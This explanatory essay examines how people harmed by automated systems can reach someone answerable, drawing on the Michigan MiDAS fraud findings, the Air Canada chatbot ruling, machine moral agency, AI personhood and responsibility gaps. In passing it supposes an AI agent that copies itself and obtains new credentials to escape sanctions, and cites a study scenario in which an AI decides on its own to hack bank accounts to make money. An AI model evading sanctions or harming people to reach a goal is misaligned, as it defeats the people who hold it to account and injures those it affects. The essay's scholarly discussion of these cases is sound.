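# Human Responsibility After Automated Systems Act: Refusal, Reversal, Recourse, Answerability and Repair

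## What it means for human responsibility to be reachable

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles decisions about people or things. Public agencies use such systems to look for benefit fraud, insurers to process claims, and lenders to decide on loans. The organisation that uses a system is its deployer. An affected person is anyone who bears the effects of a decision, whether or not they use the software. When a decision is wrong, that person needs to know whom to call, who can cancel the decision, and who will make up for the loss.

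Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits in Michigan after leaving a job at Eaton Aeroquip. On December 3, 2014, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had been ineligible, that he had intentionally misled it, and that he owed $19,910 in overpayments, penalties and interest. The agency was then using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to issue fraud findings. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2019), Bauserman appealed the finding online the next day. He also wrote to the agency several times, twice enclosing a letter from Eaton confirming that it had not employed him while he was drawing benefits. The agency kept sending reminders of the debt, and in June 2015 it took his state and federal tax refunds.

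Calling the agency would probably not have helped. State auditors found that it left 89 percent of calls unanswered during two separate weeks, according to a news brief from Michigan Building Trades. A statement from Michigan House Democrats dates the audited period to 2014. It was also unclear who could cancel the debt. The second ruling in the case, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), records that the agency forwarded Bauserman's protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back.

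Bauserman sued on September 9, 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it has since returned his money. It is hard to tell whether the lawsuit prompted this, because the agency had already transferred fraud findings from the software to trained staff in August, as its spokesman explained in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement for the wider group of claimants seven years after Bauserman sued.

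### Six conditions

"Reachable responsibility" is a descriptive phrase for what Bauserman lacked during those months. It is not an established technical term in law or philosophy, although Kim (2026), in *When Systems Stop Absorbing Their Own Risk*, comes close to it by asking whether responsibility "remains reachable" once organisations embed decisions in automated systems. It means that an affected person can find a human or institution that must answer for an act, that has power to change its result, and that somebody can compel to repair the harm. For this to hold, six conditions have to hold:

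1. Notice: the person learns that someone has made a decision about them.
2. An identifiable human or institution: the person can tell whom to approach.
3. Evidence: the person can get the grounds for the decision and the records behind it.
4. Authority: whoever hears the complaint can change the result.
5. Time: the person can object before the harm sets in or the right to object lapses.
6. Consequence: whoever fails to answer pays some price for it.

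These conditions can fail one at a time. Bauserman knew of the debt, knew which agency claimed it, had his employer's letter and objected within a day, yet for months nobody with authority to cancel the debt did so. For Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, the failure was in notice. He said the agency's messages went to an online account that he had stopped opening once he found work. He appealed in April 2015, but the agency rejected the appeal as late and took his tax refunds, then reversed itself in November. His case was probably not unusual. Michigan law gave people 30 days to contest a fraud finding, and the state's Auditor General found that many never received notification at all, as Michigan Public (2016) reported.

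The agency and an administrative judge both rejected an appeal by Karl Williams, the third plaintiff, as late. The Supreme Court then dismissed his damages claim because he had missed a six-month limit. The agency was still collecting from him when the court ruled in 2019. The finding against Williams dates from June 2012, before MiDAS went into service, so his case shows that a deadline can put responsibility out of reach even when no automation is involved.

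The evidence was all weak. A 2016 audit concluded that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The plaintiffs alleged that the agency's questionnaires did not state the grounds for suspicion. The court ruled before any trial, so it took their allegations as true without testing them. Someone who does not know the grounds of an accusation can do little to rebut it beyond denying it.

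### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose a programmer's mistake leads a system to treat late pay cheques as current wages, and an agency sends false debt notices to a thousand people. People who ask who is responsible may mean quite different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating causal, role, liability and moral responsibility. Answerability, the duty to explain and justify an act to those entitled to ask, is a fifth sense.

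The programmer's mistake is causally responsible for the bills. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The software and the late payment are also causes by that test.

A supervisor whose job includes checking a sample of notices before they go out has role responsibility. This responsibility exists before anything has gone wrong, and it can be unfair. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties.

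A manager who learns that the bills are false and sends the next batch anyway is to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of blame require that a person helped cause the outcome, had some knowledge of the likely consequences and was free to act otherwise. When it seems that someone should be held responsible but no human meets such conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

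The state is liable when a court orders it to repay the thousand people, even if nobody in the treasury did anything wrong. The agency's director is answerable to each of them and owes them an explanation, whether or not the director knew about the mistake. The software can be a cause and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues exclude it from blame and liability, in keeping with the prevailing view that machines are not moral agents.

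Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, puts answerability first, treating responsibility as mainly a practice of justification in which people give reasons for what they do to everyone their actions affect. For someone who has received a false debt notice, answerability does tend to come first, because it is hard to establish blame or liability until somebody has explained what happened. But answerability alone would not have got Bauserman a refund, even if it had produced a good explanation.

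### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

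Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information, though the forum need not impose any. He uses the broad word "consequences" deliberately, since many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective at securing redress. By the same reasoning, transparency falls short of accountability, because an agency can publish everything without any particular body scrutinising it.

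Michigan had several forums, some stronger than others. The Auditor General could investigate the agency and criticise it in public. Bovens observes that audit offices usually depend on parliaments to enforce their recommendations, and in December 2016 Michigan's legislature wrote the agency's reforms into law. The state's Supreme Court went further in 2022. It ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch or an adequate remedy already exists. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is merely "a hope or a wish". Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature may create such claims. The claimants had to wait while the two sides disputed who could impose this consequence on the state.

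Bovens's definition does not require that the affected person get anything. A parliament could question an agency closely and force out its director while every false debt stayed on the books. For responsibility to be reachable, the affected person must also be able to start the forum's process, and the forum's judgement must be able to change that person's result. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) support part of this requirement in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, where they argue that people harmed by a blameworthy act almost always qualify for a place in the forum, with power to demand explanations.

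### Many hands, and three other barriers

An account of responsibility based on an actor and a forum works only if someone can find the actor. Often so many people have contributed to an outcome that it is hard to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Each of these might not have been fatal without the others.

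In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the problem of "many hands" as the first of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit the argument and describe four levels at which the problem occurs. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams build separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and faults can lie in the hardware or where it meets the code. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, involves more people. One group chooses the data, another trains the model, and both often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained.

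The second barrier is that developers treat "bugs" as a natural hazard for which nobody is at fault. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because some error is expected. If a developer advertises a skin-cancer detector as 94 percent accurate, any missed cancer can be dismissed as part of the expected 6 percent error. The third barrier is that people use the computer as a scapegoat. Once they have "the computer did it" as an explanation, they stop looking for what people did. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep their rights in a product but disclaim liability for the harm it does, often in terms of service that users click through.

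The problem of many hands hinders blame more than it hinders liability or answerability. The 2022 ruling held that the state can be liable for the acts of its agents whether or not they were following official policy, so Michigan's claimants did not have to find the programmer or manager behind each false notice. Cooper and colleagues likewise accept that an accountable actor may be someone who did not directly cause the harm, but whom others designate because of their ability to pay, their rank or their ability to explain. A deployer could name an office to fill this role before it switches a system on. Affected people would then know whom to approach, but the same error could recur because naming an office would not show which component failed.

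### What speed and scale change

Automated systems can act so quickly that harm comes before notice. When a clerk prepares a decision by hand, a colleague or the affected person usually has some time to object between the suspicion and the act. Software can remove that time. The risk is greatest with an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools with limited step-by-step supervision. As Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out, an agent may run several decision points together into one continuous sequence, and the chance to intervene may have passed before a person sees the result. In Michigan, the main problem was scale rather than speed, since six months passed between Bauserman's notice and the seizure of his refunds.

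An automated system operating at scale repeats one error many times, while the number of reviewers stays small. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. One employee spending an hour on each would have needed nearly 30 years. Gray, a professor who took concerns about MiDAS to the US Department of Labor, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system could also send one claimant five or six notices of ineligibility and then a fraud notice for each. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

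The number of false findings among the 53,633 is less certain than the headlines suggested. A state review found that 93 percent were wrong, but it covered only some of the cases. The Auditor General found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, but people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Both figures still suggest that the system was wrong far more often than right in the cases examined.

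Automated decisions can take far less time to make than to dispute. The Stanford Law School commentary gives the example of the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly denied claims in batches at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A human was formally in charge of every denial. At that pace, an appeal that takes one reviewer an hour uses as much staff time as 3,000 denials. The commentary suggests that any deployer ask whether, if use of the system grew a hundredfold, the capacity to explain, intervene and correct would grow with it.

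Scale helps the people harmed in one way, because a system that makes many decisions also leaves many records. The mediator in the Michigan settlement could use the state's own data to work out how many people the system had affected, how much money the agency had seized and how much it had already refunded.

### Before and after the act

The ways of reaching human responsibility arise in a rough order, starting with refusal. An overseer, the person assigned to watch a system and intervene, may be able to stop a decision before it takes effect. Buddeberg sets demanding requirements for overseers, who must understand the proposed decision and how the system works, weigh the moral and legal considerations in each case, and have enough time to do so. The affected person may also be able to refuse a machine decision altogether.

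Once the act has happened, the next possibility is reversal, which returns things to what they were before. The agency could return Bauserman's refunds, but it could not undo the months he spent without them. If the harm persists, someone has to trace the act to the people and organisations behind it. The affected person can then use contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong to have it overturned. Recourse, by contrast, means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. It was no use to Bauserman, who had done nothing he needed to change. A contested decision may go to appeal, where the backlog of cases starts to matter.

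Repair comes last and covers what is owed when the harm can't simply be undone: compensation, correction, apology and changes to the system. Australia also had to make repairs after Robodebt, its automated welfare-debt scheme. Repair still depends on the earlier conditions. Because of the six-month limit on claims, Michigan's settlement class could include only people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after March 9, 2015, exactly six months before Bauserman sued.

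## How this question differs from whether machines can be moral agents

The Michigan claimants sued a state agency over what its software had done. In a much smaller dispute in Canada, an airline seemed to argue in its defense that the software was the responsible party.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund on November 17. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

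According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". This was Rivers's interpretation, since the airline never explained its argument. He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there. He found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

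This was a small claim, decided on written evidence, and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared defendant might do better. But Rivers decided who had to pay without asking whether the chatbot understood anything. Philosophers disagree about that question, which concerns machine moral agency, the supposed capacity of a machine to have duties and deserve praise or blame.

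### Theories of machine moral agency

The most permissive of the main theories does not require a moral agent to have a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) count a system as an agent if it can change state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), change state without one (autonomy), and change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe it by. They then define morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If a hospital set the threshold for its dosing software at the maximum safe dose, and the software met the three criteria, a single overdose would make the software evil, although it intended nothing.

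Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for the good or evil of which it is the source, and keep "responsible" for agents with the right intentions. Their "accountable" is close to causal responsibility. It includes no duty to explain, so a machine could be a moral agent in this sense without owing its victims anything. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that whether a program counts as a moral agent then depends on who is looking at it. A user may think the program appears to act for itself, while its designer can see that it follows a fixed table it cannot modify. From the designer's point of view, the program is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility.

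Other philosophers think moral agency requires consciousness. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. A moral agent has to respond to moral reasons, and Véliz argues that this requires caring about them. If someone asks such a creature to stop treading on her foot because it hurts, the creature may step off, but it has never felt pain, so it is doubtful that her pain was its reason.

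A critic could reply that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz answers that programmed rules are only proxies for moral reasons. A machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and each exception a programmer added would leave other cases uncovered. This answer works better against machines that follow explicit rules than against those that learn from many examples of human judgement. The argument from feeling doesn't depend on this answer, because it would apply however well a machine behaved.

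List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from organisations instead. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals, and List takes this as a provisional reason to believe that they really are agents. The same can hold for AI systems. But pursuing goals is not enough for responsibility, or animals would be responsible too. List adds three conditions:

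- Moral agency: the entity can judge its choices right or wrong and respond to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has, or can reasonably get, the information needed to make them.
- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, including compliance departments and ethics committees. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet them as well.

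List illustrates why this matters with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List attributes this to a search for guilty individuals that left out the company itself. He does not argue that an entity must be responsible just because somebody ought to be. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the great damage it may cause, even when no human is to blame.

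Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, focuses on how people hold others responsible and asks which of these practices could work on a machine. Sanctions might work if they changed the machine's later behavior. Tigard admits that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system more intelligent than humans.

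It might make sense to blame a machine even if it is not blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges (2024) defend this view in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* by examining what blame does for people. They doubt that blame could serve as retribution against a machine, because it does not seem to hurt the machine, and they see no value in retribution anyway. Blame could change a machine's behaviour if engineers gave the machine a way to learn from criticism. The other functions of blame depend less on the machine. People who condemn a self-driving car for putting speed before pedestrians' safety can start a conversation among themselves about what is acceptable, much as they discuss the crimes of slaveholders who are long dead. They can also protest, show solidarity with the victims, and stop relying on the car. Altehenger and Menges conclude that there is a reason to blame AI systems, though other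 reasons may outweigh it.

### Four combinations

None of these theories settles whether an affected person can reach a human or institution that must answer. Either answer to the question about machines can go with either answer to the question about people:

| | Human responsibility is reachable | Human responsibility is not reachable |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is not a moral agent** | Air Canada's chatbot misinforms Moffatt, and a tribunal makes the airline pay. | MiDAS accuses Bauserman of fraud, and for months nobody with authority cancels the debt. |
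| **The machine is a moral agent** | A self-driving car capable of moral judgement injures a pedestrian. Its operator is known and insured, investigates the crash and pays. | A trading system with the same capacity ruins an investor. Its owner is dead and it has no assets. |

The examples in the upper row are real, assuming that neither system was a moral agent. Those in the lower row are hypothetical on any theory that requires moral agents to have moral understanding. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, some existing software would probably belong in the lower row, but each case would stay in the same column, because Moffatt would still get the money and Bauserman would still be waiting.

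Suppose that Air Canada's chatbot had been a full moral agent, able to understand that it had misled Moffatt, a grieving customer, and to regret it. It would still have had no money for a refund and no authority to change the fare rules, and Moffatt could not have sued it. Similarly, if a call-centre worker, who is certainly a moral agent, had given the same wrong answer, the customer would normally claim from the airline. This is because employers have vicarious liability for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work. List quotes a referee who suggested extending vicarious liability to AI systems that act unreasonably while advancing their deployer's purposes, even if those systems cannot respond to moral reasons.

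Blaming the chatbot would not have produced the refund either. Altehenger and Menges do not count compensation as one of the functions of blame, and they treat fines and payments as a separate part of holding someone responsible.

Proving that a machine is only a tool also does not help a victim find the person using it. A firm could run a simple debt-collection program through a chain of shell companies in several countries, and the people the program wrongly billed might never learn who owned it. The victims would then have nobody to approach, even if everyone agreed that the program had no moral agency and that some human was to blame.

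### If a machine could answer for itself

The two questions are harder to separate if machines might one day answer for their own actions. List argues that autonomous systems are new agents, distinct from the people who made them, just as adults are distinct from their parents. Parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. On this account, people are responsible for an AI system's actions only so far as they operated, authorised or designed it, and in some cases their combined responsibility may not cover all of the harm. The responsibility gap is the problem of who must answer for the rest. If machines came to meet List's three conditions, they could take on some of the remaining responsibility.

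The comparison with parents seems weak for most commercial systems. A company that deploys an AI system chooses its task and profits from its work, so it is more like an employer. List, who does not suggest that deployers should escape responsibility, proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be responsible or human representatives take on the responsibility in full. Assets or insurance would back either arrangement, so nobody could avoid paying by saying that "the algorithm did it".

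*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulty and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability plausibly fill a gap only where a group can be held responsible on independent grounds. The second objection matters more for victims, because a contract that names a responsible party is of limited use if that party had no real connection with the harm and no means of preventing the next one.

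The objection is partly right. If a machine could explain its decisions, overturn them and pay for its mistakes out of its own funds, a victim might have little practical need for a human. Véliz would deny that such a machine understood its own apology, but Moffatt was asking for a refund, which a machine could pay without that understanding. Even then, somebody would need the power to make the machine pay if it refused, and the victim would need somewhere else to go if it wrongly rejected the complaint.

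### Legal personhood for AI

A society could give a machine a legal identity without deciding whether it is a moral agent. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues develop a broader version in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because doing so is useful, and they think it can confer some of these without the others. For example, an AI system could be open to sanctions without having a vote. Above all, they think the bundle should be "addressable", meaning that others can identify the entity, communicate with it and impose consequences on it.

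Leibo and colleagues' central case is an AI agent with no owner. Someone builds a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and then the builder dies. Years later the system causes harm, and the victim has no human to sue. Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself, since its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell corporations. If the owners do not appear in court and satisfy the claim, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the judgment. Courts do this because a ship is valuable and they can seize it when they cannot reach its owner, not because they suppose that ships are conscious.

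Requiring every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues expect this to fail in two ways. A sponsor may argue that it neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did, or it may die or disappear behind anonymous companies. A legislature could address the first problem by making sponsors liable without fault. The second is harder to solve, but their suggestion of registered capital or insurance looks useful because money set aside in advance remains available after the sponsor has gone.

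They compare such a fund to the Roman *peculium*, money that an owner granted to a slave for doing business, which also capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund. With such a cap, a company that could register each of its systems as a separate person with a small fund might keep the profits and leave victims with larger claims not fully paid. Personhood would then make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Letting victims claim on the fund first and then pursue any owner they could find would avoid this.

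Software can also escape sanctions in a way that a ship cannot. Leibo and colleagues point out that an AI agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as some directors close an indebted company and open another. They propose that registrars could record which agents created which others and require a deposit that the agent forfeits for violations. They also propose that the few companies that supply the underlying models could refuse service to agents without valid credentials.

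All of this depends on people and institutions to run the register, hold the deposit and enforce the judgment. An agent that never registered would have no fund to seize, and the scheme would reach it only if others refused to do business with it. Personhood could give a victim a party to sue and some money to meet the claim. It would not by itself provide notice of the decision, the records behind it or an official who could correct a false entry. Where the system has no owner and the victim would otherwise have nothing, personhood may still be a considerable improvement.

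### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

The two questions could be logically separate and still affect each other in practice. Véliz warns that if people wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape blame and grow reckless. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about companies that attribute failures to their AI "agent". Altehenger and Menges accept that the worry is valid and that it may sometimes be a good enough reason to blame only the company. But they reply that in other cases no human is blameworthy, and that showing immediate support for a victim may be worth the risk when the real culprit is unavailable.

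How far people shift blame is an empirical question. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave online participants in Britain and the United States a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the blame each deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the first study, with 50 participants, the user only asks the system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking. The average blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

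A second study compared three versions of the story, with between 52 and 56 people reading each:

| AI agency | What happens in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Medium | The user asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| High | The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

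Blame on the user is 37 points lower in the medium version than in the low one. This drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to the AI's independence, because the user orders a crime only in the low version. Comparing the medium and high versions is more informative because the user is innocent of the hacking in both. The AI is much more independent in the high version, but blame on the user hardly changes.

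Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both had performed the same action. When another version added the system's developer, participants saw the developer as a strong cause and gave lower causal ratings to the user, but not to the AI. It seems that people can hold one human less responsible when a second is involved, without holding the machine any less responsible.

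These experiments changed what the AI did and did not test whether the word "agent" alone makes a difference when the facts stay the same. Older robot studies come somewhat closer. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* summarises one in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. In another, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result. But both studies concern how much people blame the robot, and a person can blame a robot more without blaming its owner less.

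The best evidence of blame shifting away from companies comes from *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), which combined correlational and experimental work using real-life scenarios. People who perceived more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and held the company less accountable. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that participants did not generally blame AI agents more or less than humans or corporations. The one odd exception was that they blamed an AI agent less when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused none by luck. Stuart and Kneer hypothesize that people do this to avoid responsibility gaps.

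So the worry has some support, mostly where people see a mind in a company's machine. The ratings measure opinion, which a tribunal can disregard, as Rivers did in a single paragraph. But a tribunal hears only the cases people bring, and a customer who thinks a chatbot made its own mistake may never complain to the airline. None of these experiments measured whether participants would have known whom to ask for a refund.

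## Who owes an answer when no human chose the outcome

Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It is harder to say who should answer when everyone has been careful and a machine still does harm that nobody ordered or expected. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term. One of his examples is an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and keeps adjusting its own settings. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, and the delay causes a large financial loss. Matthias's argument that nobody may be responsible has five steps:

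1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A machine that learns in service changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
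4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the things it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

The third step needs the most support, and Matthias supports it by describing how programmers have lost control in stages. A programmer writes every line of a conventional program and can inspect it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so their designers have to permit mistakes. An autonomous agent may act where its creator cannot see it, so the creator may discover a fault only much later.

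But people who cannot predict a particular mistake may still know that mistakes will happen. Matthias accepts that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, though he treats this as a separate point. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, arguing that knowing how often elevators perform well does not rule out errors. This seems too quick, because a manufacturer that knows its elevators will occasionally strand someone can add an override button or set money aside for claims without knowing who will be stranded or when.

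Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft understands the situation and has made no targeting error. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices they did not predict. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not control its choice of target. Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

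Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society has to find some way to live with the gap. Sparrow also holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A gap would therefore deprive them of an explanation as well as someone to hold responsible.

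### Four gaps instead of one

These are different losses, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate them:

| Gap | What is at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
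| Public accountability | Explanations from public agencies to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot easily examine |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and their will and ability to fulfil it | Engineers look only at a system's technical benefits |

Matthias and Sparrow are mostly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that any of these responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. Bureaucracies had the problem of many hands long before machine learning made decisions harder to explain.

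The gaps can also occur separately. A doctor who carelessly relies on a diagnostic system she does not understand may be to blame and still be unable to tell the patient why the system was wrong. If she uses it carefully and explains its limits, the patient at least has an explanation, even though there may be nobody to blame.

### Whether the gaps matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic. According to Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots produce responsibility gaps but denies that these have to be a problem. Champagne replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a "gap" in "responsibility" already means that people cannot be indifferent to it. The reply settles little, since Königs could make the same point without the word "gap". A more useful question would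 be what people lose when there is nobody to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that when nobody has to answer for a harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, people who feel wronged have no legitimate target for their anger, and designers and operators who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm. The loss of compensation seems the easiest to avoid. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The lost incentive is harder to replace, because insurance may pay a victim without making anyone more careful.

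John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A choice is tragic when every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, for example, will fail one of them. People who make such choices may carry the burden for years, and handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Danaher thinks that handing the choice to a machine could reduce the burden, provided society accepts the resulting responsibility gap.

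This is a good reason not to look for someone to blame after every tragic choice. But the family of the patient who died might still reasonably ask why the hospital used a machine and how the machine ranked the patients. The hospital could answer both questions without blaming the doctor. Danaher's argument therefore supports leaving no one to blame much better than it supports leaving the family without an explanation.

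### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They develop the argument in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), which defines a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, yet no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. Blame therefore cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign, so they conclude that the idea of a gap is incoherent.

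The argument seems to work against that definition, but other definitions can avoid it. Sparrow can say that an army should not use a weapon unless somebody would be responsible for what it does, without saying that there is a reason to blame somebody for the bombing. That condition can go unmet without contradiction.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's explanation of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more persuasive. Sometimes the outcome was an accident, and nobody deserves blame. In other cases people overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is to blame for getting into the car. Likewise, engineers whose negligence led to a self-driving car's crash can be to blame even though they were nowhere near the road.

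They also accuse Sparrow of using the wrong comparison. He observes that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks it strange that young children escape blame. But Sparrow makes the comparison with children himself. He argues that child soldiers are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them, but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. Yet most people would surely blame the adults who sent them to fight. This suggests that a commander can be to blame for deploying something they cannot control.

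Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the real problem is a control gap. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it has no moral understanding, should imitate. They test for a gap by asking whether the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, for example through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

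This approach is useful for preventing harm, but it offers less to someone who has already been hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. She is not negligent, the risk is acceptable, and she is not to blame. They do not discuss whether she owes the person she hit an explanation.

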